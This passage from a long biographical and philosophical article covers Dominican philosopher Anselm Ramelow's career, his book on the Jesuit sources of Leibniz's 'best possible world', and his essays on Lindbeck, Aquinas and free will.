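# Anselm Ramelow, O.P.: Career, Leibniz Scholarship and Path to Artificial Intelligence

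## Education, religious life and academic posts

Anselm Ramelow (born Tilman Ramelow in Hamburg in 1964) is a German Dominican friar, a Catholic priest and a professor of philosophy at the Dominican School of Philosophy and Theology (DSPT) in Berkeley, California. He trained first as a historian and then as a historian of philosophy, and wrote his doctorate on where Leibniz got the idea that God chose the best of all possible worlds. Since 2017 he has also written and lectured on artificial intelligence, mostly at universities and Catholic institutes, and in May 2024 at Google's headquarters.

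Ramelow's work on AI is connected to his work on Leibniz, since asking whether a machine could think, choose or be someone raises questions about mind, free will and personhood. He first taught a course called "What is a Person?" in 2007, ten years before his earliest listed talk on AI. In *AI and Ethics*, Ramelow (2025) discussed the technology's dangers in terms of dignity, personal relationships, moral growth and authenticity, which are topics in moral philosophy rather than engineering. YCP Silicon Valley, a branch of an association of young Catholic professionals, introduced him to its members as a philosopher of free will, aesthetics and miracles who had "more recently" taken up the philosophy of technology.

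Most of the public record of his career comes from his own curriculum vitae, Ramelow (2026), and the pages of institutions that employ him or host his talks. These sources are good evidence for degrees, dates and course titles, but poor evidence for how other scholars rate him.

### The order, the school and the consortium

The letters O.P. after Ramelow's name stand for Order of Preachers, the formal name of the Dominicans. St Dominic founded the order in 1216. According to the Adrian Dominican Sisters, an American congregation in the same tradition, Dominic thought study so important to preaching that he let members skip other duties that interfered with it. It is therefore not unusual for a Dominican friar to spend his career teaching philosophy.

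Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) was a Dominican, and Thomism is the philosophy that develops his thought. Thomists keep the framework Aquinas took from Aristotle: natural things consist of matter and form, they act toward ends, and the human intellect does something that no bodily organ can do. An 1879 encyclical by Pope Leo XIII gave Thomism a privileged place in Catholic education. It remains DSPT's guiding philosophy, though the school does not treat it as a closed system. In its *Philosophy Project*, a programme of themed seminars, DSPT concedes that Aquinas's texts sometimes hold no ready answer to a modern question. The school works on the assumption that his principles, if they are correct, will still apply after a good deal of what it calls "translation". It wants to treat AI, among other topics, in this way.

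DSPT is an official study centre of the order and belongs to the order's Western Province, in the western United States. According to GTU's profile of the school, it offers a three-year Master of Divinity (M.Div.) for future priests and two-year master's degrees in philosophy and in theology.

GTU is the Graduate Theological Union, the Berkeley consortium to which DSPT belongs. Five Protestant seminaries formed it in 1962. In 1964 St Albert's College, as DSPT was then called, became the first Catholic seminary to join, according to GTU's history. The consortium itself confers a Master of Arts and the Ph.D., while its eight member schools offer other degrees, according to GTU's *Schools and Centers*. This matters for Ramelow's career because DSPT has no doctorate of its own, and its professors supervise doctoral students by joining the GTU's core doctoral faculty, which has more than fifty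 members, according to GTU.

### From Freiburg to Berkeley

Ramelow first studied history, art history, Greek and philosophy at the University of Freiburg. He received an M.A. in history in 1990, with the highest grade. The historian Ernst Schulin directed his thesis on Antoine Nicolas Servin, a French writer on criminal law in the second half of the eighteenth century. Voltaire, Marat and Robespierre took part in the debate over criminal law in those decades, but historians had paid it little attention. Ramelow placed Servin between the radicals and old-regime writers, and compared the theories with actual practice, which often differed from them. He used a somewhat similar method in his Leibniz book, where he also looked for the half-forgotten writers behind a famous idea.

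At Freiburg, Ramelow studied medieval philosophy with Klaus Jacobi and the philosophy of law with Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who was also a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He also studied Gothic architecture there with Wilhelm Schlink, "extensively" by his own account. In Munich he worked on free will with the philosopher Dieter Henrich, an authority on Kant and German Idealism, and with the Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg. He had earlier trained in music at the conservatory in Hamburg. He later used much of this in his own courses.

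Ramelow received his doctorate in philosophy, magna cum laude, from the University of Munich in 1995. The Hanns Seidel Stiftung, a Munich foundation, funded his doctoral work with a full scholarship. In his thesis, he traced the idea of a best possible world back through Jesuit debates about freedom and God's foreknowledge. His committee consisted of Robert Spaemann and the historian of philosophy Rolf Schönberger.

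Spaemann (1927–2018) was one of the best-known Catholic philosophers in postwar Germany. He held a chair at Munich and wrote on ethics, on purpose in nature and on what it is to be a person; his book on the last of these has the English title *Persons: The Difference between 'Someone' and 'Something'*. With him Ramelow studied personhood, evolutionary theory and final causality, meaning explanation by ends or purposes. The connection long outlasted the degree. Ramelow attended the colloquium for Spaemann's eightieth birthday in 2007, reviewed *Persons* for the journal *The Thomist* the year after, and published translations of six of his texts between 2000 and 2019. In his profile for the school, DSPT's *Fr. Anselm Ramelow, OP*, he names seven authors from whom he has learned: Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Hegel, Max Scheler, Theodor W. Adorno and Spaemann. Spaemann is the only one of the seven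 who taught him in person. (Adorno, a Marxist critic of modern culture, is the name one would least expect from a Thomist.)

After his doctorate, Ramelow taught a logic course at a seminary in Wigratzbad, in southern Germany, and began studying theology. He entered the Dominican Order as a novice in 1996. In 2002 he received two theological degrees in Berkeley, an M.Div. and an M.A. with a thesis on the Lutheran theologian George Lindbeck. A Dominican, a Lutheran and a Jesuit examined the thesis at the Graduate Theological Union. He took solemn (permanent) vows in January 2002 and became a deacon that June and a priest on 7 June 2003.

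DSPT lists the theology M.A. as its own degree, but Ramelow's CV and his GTU directory entry, *Anselm Ramelow, OP*, list it as a GTU degree. The difference is probably administrative. The accreditor WSCUC's programme list, *Dominican School of Philosophy and Theology*, includes a "GTU Common MA" among the degrees at DSPT, so a student could evidently belong to the school and graduate from the GTU consortium.

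Ramelow's publications carry two names because he took the religious name Anselm when he entered the order. His doctoral thesis came out as a book under the name Tilman Ramelow in 1997, a year after he became a novice, and his later work is by Anselm Ramelow. Library catalogues link the two names. *Ramelow, Tilman*, a record in IxTheo, the theological bibliography kept at Tübingen, uses his baptismal name as the main heading and lists "Ramelow, Anselm" and both orders of the double name as variants. The catalogue therefore lists his recent article on AI and the mind under Tilman, although he had stopped publishing under that name long before he wrote about computers.

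### Posts

Ramelow taught two electives in Berkeley before he held an appointment there, one on Leibniz's *Theodicy* in autumn 2000, while he was still a student of theology, and one on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* in spring 2002. In the academic year 2002–2003 he was an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco, where he taught "Great Philosophical Questions", an introductory course on Plato, Boethius, Descartes and Sartre. He then spent a year in a parish. He has taught at DSPT since 2004 and has belonged to the GTU's core doctoral faculty since September 2005, in two areas: systematic theology and philosophy, and religion and the arts. The GTU dates his arrival to 2004, presumably counting from the DSPT appointment.

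In May 2016 he also became a senior fellow at the Berkeley Institute, a study centre for students and scholars. By the end of 2025 he had given fourteen of its four-week seminars, two of them on architecture and others on suffering, the ethics of Aquinas, friendship, and whether people can be moral without God.

Ramelow calls himself "Professor of Philosophy" in the heading of his CV but lists his DSPT post, from 2004 to the present, as "Associate Professor". The heading is surely right, since DSPT and the GTU both use the full title. The other entry seems not to have been updated after a promotion, whose date he does not give. He also dates his visiting professorship at the Hochschule für Philosophie, a Jesuit school in Munich, to April–July 2009, but dates the two courses he taught there, a lecture course on medieval philosophy and a seminar introducing Aquinas, to spring 2008. Both inconsistencies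 were already in a version of the CV that he drew up around 2018. The Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome, confirms the Munich teaching in its notice for Ramelow's lecture *Machines and Animals*, but gives no year. He taught in Munich for one semester, in either 2008 or 2009.

### Teaching

Ramelow has taught a survey of modern philosophy every autumn since 2004 and one of contemporary philosophy every spring since 2005. According to DSPT's *Current Courses*, he is scheduled to teach the modern survey and a course called "The One Creator God" in autumn 2026, then the contemporary survey and an elective on the philosophy of technology in spring 2027.

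Ramelow's electives reflect his interests. In the early years they were mostly on German philosophy, with courses on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* in 2004, Gadamer in 2005, Schleiermacher in 2006 and Fichte in 2007. He taught Hegel more often than any other philosopher, with separate courses on the *Phenomenology*, the philosophy of religion and the aesthetics, and another on Hegel and Kierkegaard. He also taught the later Wittgenstein in 2002 and Heidegger's *Being and Time* in 2014. His electives on medieval philosophy were chiefly on Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, in 2010.

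From about 2009, Ramelow taught a rotation of courses organised more by problem than by author. Philosophical aesthetics became a two-part sequence that he has repeated every few years. "Does God Exist?" ran in 2010, 2015 and 2020, and "Do We Have Free Will?" ran the following spring each time. A course on miracles ran in 2012, 2018 and 2024. He has also published most on these subjects, so his teaching and essays seem to have influenced each other.

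Ramelow describes his teaching method as a mixture of dialogue, Socratic questioning and lecture, and says he wants students to develop "resistance to misleading intellectual fashions". His CV lists twenty-two master's theses that he directed between 2005 and 2025. A number of them compare Aquinas or the Thomist tradition with a modern thinker: Hume on religious language, Quine on meaning, Buber on relations between persons, Susanne Langer on symbols. Several of the others concern art, including one on Hegel and music and one on architecture and virtue. He has also directed two GTU doctorates, the first of which, in 2019, was on the philosophy of technology. Raphael Mary Salzillo, who wrote the thesis on Hume and Aquinas in 2005, is now an assistant professor in Ramelow's department.

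### Chairing the department

Ramelow chaired DSPT's philosophy department from 2008 to 2014 and from 2016 to 2022, and has chaired it again since 2024. The school lists him as chair in its description of the seminars that began in autumn 2026.

The largest change came early, in June 2009, when the faculty decided to replace the B.A. in philosophy with an expanded M.A., as DSPT's *New Organization to the Master of Arts (Philosophy) Program* (2009) announced. DSPT's *Academic Requirements for Admission to the B.A. Program* describes the B.A. as two years of upper-division courses, best suited to people who wanted a second bachelor's degree or who had begun college elsewhere and wished to finish with a philosophy major. The new M.A. covered both the history of philosophy and its systematic branches, and applicants no longer needed a B.A. in philosophy.

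Ramelow lists "transforming our B.A. program into a Graduate program" among his work as chair, and the dates support this, since the change came during his first term. The school's announcement attributes the decision to the faculty as a whole. He seems to have led and carried out a change that his colleagues voted for, or at least agreed to. The change has lasted, as the accreditor's current list includes an M.A. in philosophy at DSPT but no B.A.

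He also added an examination option to the M.A. and wrote the programme's reviews for the accreditor in 2014 and 2017. He served on a committee to explore a further aim, a doctoral programme in philosophy at DSPT itself, but the accreditor lists no such degree. Outside the department, he sat on the GTU's admissions committee for doctoral applicants in five different years and on its Faculty Council from 2018 to 2022, and he chaired the search for a DSPT president.

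An undated DSPT notice, *Philosophy Department to focus on God made manifest*, credits Ramelow, the department's chair, with organising its courses around that theme through 2027, including classes on divine action, prophecy, medieval mystics and atheism. The current project, "Thomism in Dialogue", overlaps with this theme and runs from 2026 to 2029. Six faculty members, including Ramelow, take turns teaching a seminar each semester. Margarita Vega has the first, "Aquinas Today"; later ones are to put Thomism in dialogue with modern physics, phenomenology, analytic philosophy of language and evolutionary biology.

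## Leibniz and the origins of the best of all possible worlds

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, believed that God compared all the worlds he could have made and created the best one. This belief is hard to reconcile with freedom. A perfectly good God cannot prefer a worse world to a better one, so it seems that God had only one option. If God had to create this world, then everything in it had to happen, including whatever people think they decide for themselves.

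As a young man Leibniz more or less accepted that whatever happens is necessary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he reasoned in a letter of 1671 that whatever happens is best "and therefore necessary", though he added that this kind of necessity took nothing away from freedom. Spinoza went further and held that nothing could have been otherwise. Leibniz met Spinoza in 1676, and afterwards developed several ways to maintain that this is the best possible world without accepting that it is necessary.

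Ramelow traced the idea of a best world to Jesuits, mostly Spanish, who had argued about free will in the decades before Leibniz was born. His thesis became a German book of about 500 pages, *Gott, Freiheit, Weltenwahl* ("God, Freedom, Choice of Worlds"; Ramelow 1997), which deals first with possibility, then with God's foreknowledge of free choices, and finally with whether choosing the best is necessary. He regards this history as typical of modern metaphysics, which in his view "thinks mainly in terms of freedom and possibility".

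### What is possible

The first chapter starts with High Scholasticism, the university theology of Aquinas's century and the years around it. This background matters because Leibniz's main defence against Spinoza depends on what "possible" means. If a world is possible only when God could will it, and God wills only the best, then only one world is possible, as Spinoza held.

Leibniz held that worlds are possible or impossible in themselves, whatever God wants. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a winged horse is possible because the idea contains no contradiction, while a winged wingless horse is impossible. The things in a possible world must also be able to exist together, a condition Leibniz called compossibility. An unstoppable force and an immovable object are each possible, but no world could contain both.

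On this view God does not decide what is possible, any more than he decides what two and three add up to. The worlds he does not create remain possible, so he has real alternatives to choose from. It is less clear what an uncreated possibility is. Leibniz told the French theologian Antoine Arnauld that pure possibilities have no reality except in God's understanding.

### Middle knowledge

Ramelow's second chapter concerns the theory of middle knowledge, or *scientia media*. *Middle Knowledge in the Middle of the 17th Century* (Andersen, 2023) recounts that Jesuits in Portugal developed it in the 1560s. Two of them, Pedro da Fonseca and Luis de Molina, each claimed to have thought of it first. Molina published it first, in Lisbon in 1588, and it has been called Molinism ever since. He wanted to show that God can foresee and govern everything that happens even though nothing outside a person's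 will determines what that person freely chooses.

Garcia (2018), in *Leibniz, a Friend of Molinism*, explains how Molina divided God's knowledge into steps. These are ordered by dependence rather than time, since Molina's God is outside time.

1. God knows everything that could be. These truths are necessary, and God's will has no influence on them.
2. God knows what each free creature would do in each situation. These truths are contingent, because the creature could do otherwise, but God's will has no influence on them either.
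3. God decides which creatures to make and which situations to put them in. From this decision and the second step together, he knows everything that will happen.

The second step is called "middle" knowledge because, like the first, it comes before God decides anything and, like the third, it concerns things that could have been different.

Suppose, for example, that Anna finds a lost wallet and can either return it or keep it. God can arrange for her to find it when she is alone or when a friend is with her. That makes four possible worlds, none of them contradictory. Now suppose that Anna would freely keep the wallet if she were alone and freely return it if her friend were there.

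| | Anna returns the wallet | Anna keeps the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is alone | Possible, but God cannot create it | God can create it |
| Her friend is there | God can create it | Possible, but God cannot create it |

God can put Anna on an empty street, but he cannot also have her freely return the wallet there, because she wouldn't. He could make her return it, but then she would not be doing so freely. If she would keep the wallet in both situations, God could not create any world in which she freely returns it in either one. This is awkward for anyone who believes in the best possible world, because the best of the four may be the one where Anna is honest with nobody watching, and God cannot create that world. In the 1970s the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this limit on God's options to explain how a good God could permit evil.

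The example leaves out that Anna's friend is there only if the friend freely chooses to come. God therefore also has to know what the friend would do, what everyone who affects the friend would do, and so on. He has to compare whole histories in which everyone's choices fit together, rather than plan for Anna alone. Such a history is very close to what Leibniz meant by a possible world.

Molina wrote of infinitely many "orders of things" in which God could place a free will. Andersen follows the idea as far as Immanuel Kant, who taught students in the 1790s that middle knowledge was about what would be possible in another world. By then the theory had lost its original purpose of protecting human freedom, and Kant shows no awareness of that purpose in his lecture.

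The main opponents of middle knowledge were Dominicans. One of them, Domingo Báñez, taught that God moves the human will in a way that cannot fail. On his view, the only reason it is true that Anna would return the wallet is that God has willed it. Molina objected that this would destroy her freedom. Báñez answered that God can make a free act inevitable, even if humans cannot understand how. Ramelow joined the Dominicans soon after finishing his thesis on their Jesuit opponents.

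### Antonio Pérez

The Jesuit in the book's subtitle, Antonio Pérez (1599–1649), is little known outside specialist circles. Soliani (2023) writes in *Antonio Pérez (1599-1649) sobre la identidad intencional* that he studied at Salamanca from 1618 to 1624 and later taught theology at the Jesuits' Roman College. Several of his theological works came out only after his death, and many of his lecture courses exist in manuscript, which may help to explain why historians of philosophy overlooked him. The Jesuit rule of studies required teachers to follow Aquinas, but Pérez's favourite was Peter Auriol, a fourteenth-century Franciscan whom he described as the most acute thinker he had read.

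Historians call the metaphysics of Pérez and his circle "connectionist" because it centred on an essential connection between God and creatures. Andersen finds a strong version of it in Luke Wadding, an Irish Jesuit who taught in Spain at the same time. Wadding argued that the statement "human beings are rational animals" would be true even if no human beings existed. He reasoned that such a truth cannot depend on creatures that might never have existed, so it must rest on something that exists by its own nature, and only God does. He concluded that God himself is the possibility of possible things. This account of uncreated possibility resembles Leibniz's answer to Arnauld, although Leibniz spoke only of God's understanding.

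Ramelow's table of contents lists Pérez under the second chapter, on "elements of possible worlds". Ramelow argues more broadly that the concept of a best possible world, which he considers unknown before Leibniz's time, came out of these Jesuits' theories of free will. He also claims to have found many new sources. A shorter abstract of the book makes the stronger claim that it presents "hitherto unknown sources of Leibniz' thought". Pérez died when Leibniz was three, so any influence must have come through books, manuscripts or other people.

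### Must God choose the best?

The third chapter is about whether there is any necessity to choose the best, which Ramelow calls a main theme of late scholastic thought in the seventeenth century. Leibniz answered by distinguishing different kinds of necessity. Something is metaphysically necessary if its opposite contains a contradiction, as with two plus three making five. A choice is morally necessary if a wise agent is certain to make it because it is the best, even though choosing something else would involve no contradiction.

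For Leibniz, a world that is free of contradictions is possible even if another world is better. God will certainly create the better world, but he will do so because it is better and not because the other is impossible. In the *Theodicy* of 1710, Leibniz wrote of God that "metaphysically speaking, he could have chosen or done what was not the best", although morally speaking he could not.

The term "moral necessity" came to Leibniz from two sources. Lawyers used it to mean obligation, and so did Leibniz. In *Moral Necessity*, the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams agrees with the scholar Michael Murray that Leibniz also had a richer meaning in mind, one that explains why someone chooses as they do. Two Jesuits from Seville, Diego Ruiz de Montoya (1562–1632) and Diego Granado (1571–1632), had used the term in this second way. They held that a free choice is neither metaphysically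 nor physically necessary, but is morally necessary given what the agent wants and sees as good. Granado applied this to God, holding that God is absolutely free when he wills the best, even though it is morally necessary that he wills it.

An obvious objection is that moral necessity only changes the vocabulary. Either God must create the best world or he need not, and some commentators think Leibniz never escaped that choice. Adams, more sympathetically, thinks Leibniz saw a real contrast between "blind" necessity and the way a good reason moves someone who understands it. But he concludes that moral necessity is "unlikely to lead us to a much softer reading" of Leibniz's determinism. One of Leibniz's tests for a necessary truth was whether a finite proof could reduce it to an identity, such as "A is A". Free choices count as contingent because the proof would never end. Adams compares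 this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true but cannot be proved, an even number that breaks the rule is still impossible. In the same way, choosing otherwise might be incoherent even though no proof could show it.

Leibniz sometimes applied the term "moral necessity" to every voluntary choice, including sinful ones, which seems to mean that Adam was bound to fall. In 1711 his Jesuit friend Bartholomew Des Bosses persuaded him to use the term only for good choices. Adams doubts that Leibniz was entirely sincere about this, because Leibniz was again writing in the last months of his life that every mind follows its strongest inclination by moral necessity.

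### How much did Leibniz owe the Jesuits?

Ramelow, like Sven Knebel before him, looked for the origins of Leibniz's optimism among the Jesuits. Knebel's *Necessitas moralis ad optimum* (1991) argued that Ruiz and Granado invented it. The *Theodicy* scandalised French Jesuits, who disliked the idea that God was morally bound to choose the best. Des Bosses defended Leibniz by pointing to Spanish theologians who had said the same, and Knebel thought Des Bosses was right.

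Knebel traced the idea both to the habit of treating necessity and possibility as moral notions and to a picture of the universe that combined nature, grace and the Incarnation. He called optimism "a legitimate child of Molinism" because its concept of a world was based on middle knowledge. He added that Leibniz's debt to Jesuit theology had still not been properly acknowledged.

The Jesuit connection was therefore not "hitherto unknown" in 1997, and Ramelow's new sources must be further authors and texts. The title suggests that many of them are later than Knebel's two Jesuits, who both died in 1632. Ramelow starts from Pérez, who was then in his early thirties. He also appears to have covered far more material than Knebel could in an article of about twenty pages.

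Murray made a similar case in English in the mid-1990s. Adams accepted that the Jesuits were an important part of Leibniz's background, and thought that they deserved to be better known. He nevertheless gave four reasons for not relying on them heavily to interpret Leibniz's views on freedom:

- Leibniz was very learned but not very scholarly. He liked to say that he agreed with other writers, and did not much mind whether they had meant the same thing.
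- He often cited from memory, and when he praised these Jesuits he tended to add that he did not know their work well or had not read it recently.
- He may have disagreed with Ruiz and Granado, who contrasted moral necessity with physical necessity as well as metaphysical. It is unclear whether Leibniz did.
- The Jesuits disagreed with one another, so even if Leibniz was following them, it remains to be settled which version he followed.

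Adams was discussing Knebel and Murray, not Ramelow. But his second reason is relevant to any book about Leibniz's sources, because it is much easier to show that a Jesuit had an idea first than that Leibniz got it from him. This difficulty matters less for a history of the concept, which is about who thought of what and when, whether or not Leibniz had read them all.

Garcia avoids most of these difficulties by arguing from what Leibniz wrote. Scholars usually count Leibniz as an opponent of Molinism. He denied that any choice lacks a sufficient reason, and he wrote in the *Theodicy* that one could explain God's foreknowledge without middle knowledge. In Garcia's view, Leibniz objected only to treating middle knowledge as a separate category between the other two kinds of divine knowledge. Garcia argues that he accepted two claims essential to Molina's theory, that what a free creature would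 do in a given situation is contingent and that God knows it before willing anything.

But Leibniz changed both claims. Molina thought that Anna's situation, including her own thoughts and feelings, leaves open what she will do. Leibniz thought that it fully explains what she will do but only "inclines" her, so no contradiction would follow if she did something else. He also held that everything a person ever does belongs to the complete concept of that person. Someone who returned the wallet when alone would therefore not be Anna but another possible person, whom God could have created instead. This removes the gap between the best possible world and the best world God can create, but Molina would hardly have considered Anna free. Garcia argues that Leibniz was a "friend" of Molinism but admits that he did not believe in Molina's kind of free will. Garcia's case is therefore strong on God's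 knowledge but weaker on the free will that Molina wanted that knowledge to protect.

Ramelow's book has a modest place in more recent work. Soliani lists it among the studies of Pérez's thought and twice cites a page of it when discussing how Pérez and other Jesuits read Auriol. Andersen does not cite Ramelow and refers readers to Jacob Schmutz for Pérez's metaphysics. The field has grown a good deal since 1997. In *Moral Necessity, Possibility, and Impossibility from Leibniz to Kant*, Walschots (2024) treats the Spanish Jesuits as the accepted starting point for a vocabulary that passed through Leibniz and his German successors to Kant's moral philosophy.

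### Later papers

Ramelow began presenting this research before he finished the thesis. At the international Leibniz congress in Hanover in 1994, he gave a paper on whether there are "pure omissions", that is, whether a person can simply not act without choosing something else instead. In 2001 he published two articles on the concept of impossibility, one of them in the *Historisches Wörterbuch der Philosophie*, the standard German dictionary of philosophical concepts. He returned to Leibniz in 2009 with "The Best of All Possible Sciences", on Leibniz's "alternative beginning of modern science". Leibniz accepted that bodies obey mechanical laws but insisted that purposes also explain what happens in nature. This view probably appealed to Ramelow, a former student of Spaemann. In spring 2017 he taught a seminar on Leibniz's "metaphysics of goodness" at the Berkeley Institute.

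His 2019 paper, "God's Middle Knowledge of His Own Acts", discusses whether God, if he knows what a person would do in any situation, also knows what he himself would do, before he has decided anything. The Jesuits disagreed about this. According to Garcia, Molina said no, because God's decisions would then be necessary and he would not be free. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, said yes, because otherwise there would be something God did not know. Leibniz also said yes, reasoning that God knows what he would decide because he knows what would be best.

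Ramelow's most recent paper on the Jesuits, "Pallavicino's God in Part and Whole", is about Sforza Pallavicino (1607–1667), a cardinal, church historian and friend of the sculptor Bernini. Leibniz regretted never having met Pallavicino, according to America Magazine (2023). The paper is a chapter in *Sforza Pallavicino* (2022), a collection edited by Maarten Delbeke that is free to read online. Knebel also wrote a chapter for the collection, "Pallavicino the Optimist".

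## Books and essays on language, free will and God

After his book on Leibniz, Ramelow wrote less as a historian and took up current disputes about language, free will and God. In most of them, he argued that Aquinas's answer was better than the modern ones.

### Doctrine as grammar

Ramelow's second book, *Beyond Modernism?* (2005), is the published version of his Berkeley thesis on George Lindbeck (1923–2018), a Lutheran theologian at Yale. In *The Nature of Doctrine* (1984), Lindbeck argued that a church doctrine is mainly a rule for how the members of a community should speak and act. He took from Wittgenstein the idea that words get their meaning from their use in a shared way of life, and he compared a religion to a language and its doctrines to grammar. He rejected the traditional view that doctrines state facts, so that "Christ is Lord" is true or false like any other claim. He also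 rejected the view, held by many modern theologians, that doctrines express a religious experience that people of different faiths may share.

Lindbeck's best-known example is a crusader who shouts "Christ is Lord" while splitting an infidel's skull. Lindbeck held that the cry is false in this use because the killing contradicts the way of life that gives the words their meaning. The crusader has plausibly misunderstood what he is shouting, but most believers would say that Christ either is Lord or is not, regardless of who says so.

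In his CV, Ramelow describes Lindbeck's "postmodern" approach and modernism as "two sides of the same coin". He presumably means that both start from believers, either from their experience or from their language, and have trouble getting from there to God. He defends the traditional view against both, using a renewed Thomist theory of knowledge and language. For Aquinas, a word expresses a concept, through which the mind grasps the thing itself. A Thomist can therefore agree with Lindbeck that doctrines regulate how believers talk, and add that doctrines should do so because they are true.

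Ramelow developed the Thomist side of the argument in "Language without Reduction" (2008), which began as a public lecture at DSPT in 2006. Its subtitle refers to the "linguistic turn", the twentieth-century habit of approaching philosophical problems through language.

### Translating Aquinas on the will

In 2013 the Hamburg publisher Meiner brought out Ramelow's German translation of questions 21–24 of Aquinas's *De veritate* ("On Truth"), which deal with the good, the will, God's will and free choice. Ramelow added an afterword of almost ninety pages. He had already written on the history of the will for the *Historisches Wörterbuch der Philosophie* and published a long article in 2005 on how the concept changed between Augustine and Kant.

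The afterword discusses whether Aquinas thought the intellect determines what the will does. If so, people who saw clearly which option was best would have to take it, and Aquinas would be close to Leibniz, who thought it morally necessary for a wise agent to choose the best. Ramelow thinks this reading confuses Aquinas with a later theologian, Godfrey of Fontaines, and that Aquinas believed only the direct vision of God in heaven would leave the will no alternative.

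### "Delimiting Freedom"

In *Delimiting Freedom* (2023), an essay for the Catholic journal *Communio*, Ramelow argues that modern people tend to believe both that brain science has disproved free will and that they have a right to almost unlimited choice, even about their own biology and identity. He argues that these beliefs cannot both be true and presents Aquinas's view as the reasonable position between them.

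The best-known evidence against free will comes from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. In experiments in the 1980s, he asked people to flex a wrist or wiggle a finger at any time within thirty seconds, without planning ahead, and to note the position of a dot on a fast clock when they first felt the urge. A build-up of brain activity, the "readiness potential", began about 400 milliseconds before the urge. Later experimenters claimed to find such activity seven or more seconds ahead. These results seemed to show that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

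Citing the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ramelow notes that the seven-second predictions were only 60 per cent accurate, when guessing between two buttons would give 50. Libet also never showed that the brain activity is always followed by a movement, so it may accompany a choice without causing it. Ramelow finds support for this in the work of Aaron Schurger, who studied how electrical activity in the brain rises and falls spontaneously. People with no reason to move at one moment rather than another may use a chance peak as their cue, which Ramelow compares to a mental coin toss. Schurger's work weakens the case against free will without showing that free will exists.

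Ramelow's more ambitious argument is that determinists undermine their own science. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A scientist should accept a conclusion because the premises support it.
2. If determinism is true, physical causes in the brain produce the conclusion, whether or not the premises support it.
3. The scientist then has no way to tell good reasoning from a brain malfunction, since any attempt to check would have the same kind of cause.
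4. Anyone who argues for determinism therefore has to assume that it is false.

He adopts Spaemann's related point that calling an event determined means denying that there were alternatives, and that people first learn what an alternative is from their own choices.

Ramelow also objects that Libet tested the wrong thing, because waiting for an urge is more like waiting to sneeze than making a choice, and Libet told his subjects not to deliberate. Ramelow imagines someone who must pick one of two sealed envelopes, one containing a cheque for over a million dollars and the other a death sentence. A person who picked the death sentence would protest, although nobody forced that choice, because a free choice requires knowing what one is choosing. On this view, the subjects' free act was deciding to take part in the experiment.

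Ramelow draws his positive account of free will from Aquinas, who held that everyone necessarily wants to be happy and chooses only the means. On this view, no particular means is so good that the will has to take it, and even when the intellect recommends one, the will can still act or not act. Aquinas also thought that intellect and will have universal objects, truth and goodness in general. Ramelow infers that neither can have a bodily organ, since whatever a piece of matter contains is particular. He adds that people can decide whether to decide. In his view, no physical thing can relate to itself as a whole in this way, just as a briefcase cannot contain itself.

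### Limits and habits

The rest of the essay describes the limits of this freedom. Aquinas set a much lower standard for free will than the American writer Sam Harris, who denies that it exists. Harris has argued that free will would require knowing and controlling everything that determines one's thoughts and actions. People can move their limbs at will, but they control their breathing only partly and their digestion not at all. They cannot command their feelings, but they can try to persuade them, as a speaker persuades a parliament.

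Aquinas also accepted that the stars incline people to act in certain ways without forcing them. Ramelow gives genes and hormones the same role. Aquinas expected most people to follow their inclinations and only the wise to resist, so predictable behaviour would not have troubled him. Ramelow illustrates this with an example from Knebel's research on the Jesuits. On average, one in a thousand inhabitants of Madrid might commit a mortal sin every day, but if nobody has done so by 11:59 p.m., nobody is forced to commit one in the last minute.

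Ramelow admits that people make few conscious choices in a day. Tennis players who had to decide on every muscle movement would miss the ball, and most commuters do not reconsider their route each morning. He counts these actions as free because earlier choices still govern them, such as the player's decision to play and train the reflexes. Someone who eats when hungry and gives a reason only when asked has not necessarily made it up, because eating was reasonable all along. Ramelow argues that routine even adds to freedom, since it leaves people time to think about more important things.

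All this is sensible but does little to answer those who want unlimited choice. Ramelow argues at length with Harris, who denies free will, and hardly at all with anyone who thinks people may remake themselves as they please. He shows that people cannot choose whether to want happiness and that the body restricts what they can do. Someone who wants to use technology to change the body could accept both points and still ask why its present nature should be the limit.

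### How a compatibilist might reply

Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if determinism is true. On a simple version of the view, people act freely when they do what they have decided to do, for their own reasons and without compulsion, even if earlier causes gave them those reasons. Ramelow assumes from the start that compatibilism is wrong and says that his grounds for this will emerge as he proceeds.

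A compatibilist could accept much of the essay. Its criticisms of Libet do not depend on rejecting determinism, and the envelopes show only that freedom requires knowledge. Ramelow's account of habit is also close to the view of many compatibilists, who also think that people own their actions when those actions come from a character they helped to form.

The disagreement is mainly about reasoning. A pocket calculator obeys the laws of physics and still gets its sums right, because its designers made its physical states match arithmetic. Evolution and education may have done something similar for brains. If so, a belief could have both a physical cause and a good reason. Ramelow had already made his argument about reasoning, in much the same form, in an essay on miracles. In a review, the philosopher Michael Almeida (2014) replied that there is "absolutely no reason" to think that giving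 reasons violates the causal order.

Ramelow could answer that the calculator understands nothing and that its designers did the reasoning. But then he has to show that no physical thing could understand anything, so he needs the argument about universals. That argument can be challenged too, because the printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to every triangle. A Thomist will say that it does so only because people with minds read it that way. Philosophers still disagree about whether brain states could have meaning without such a reader.

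Ramelow's own view has a difficulty that compatibilists avoid. If the will can refuse what the intellect recommends, two people with exactly the same thoughts and desires could choose differently, and nothing about them beforehand would explain the difference. Critics of this kind of freedom say it makes the choice a matter of luck. Ramelow denies that free will is random and says the will itself determines the outcome. Leibniz thought every choice has a sufficient reason, so he would have asked why the will determined one outcome rather than another.

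### *God: Reason and Reality*

The essay on miracles is the last chapter of *God: Reason and Reality* (2014), a collection Ramelow edited for Philosophia Verlag in Munich. He also co-edits "Theologia Ignota" for the publisher, according to DSPT. The 2014 collection has a foreword by Robert Sokolowski and ten chapters, mostly on what God is like and how anyone could know. Several contributors are Dominicans, including Ramelow's colleague Michael Dodds, who wrote on what it means to call God "living". Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher of religion, argued that the puzzle about divine foreknowledge and free will comes from a deeper problem about time.

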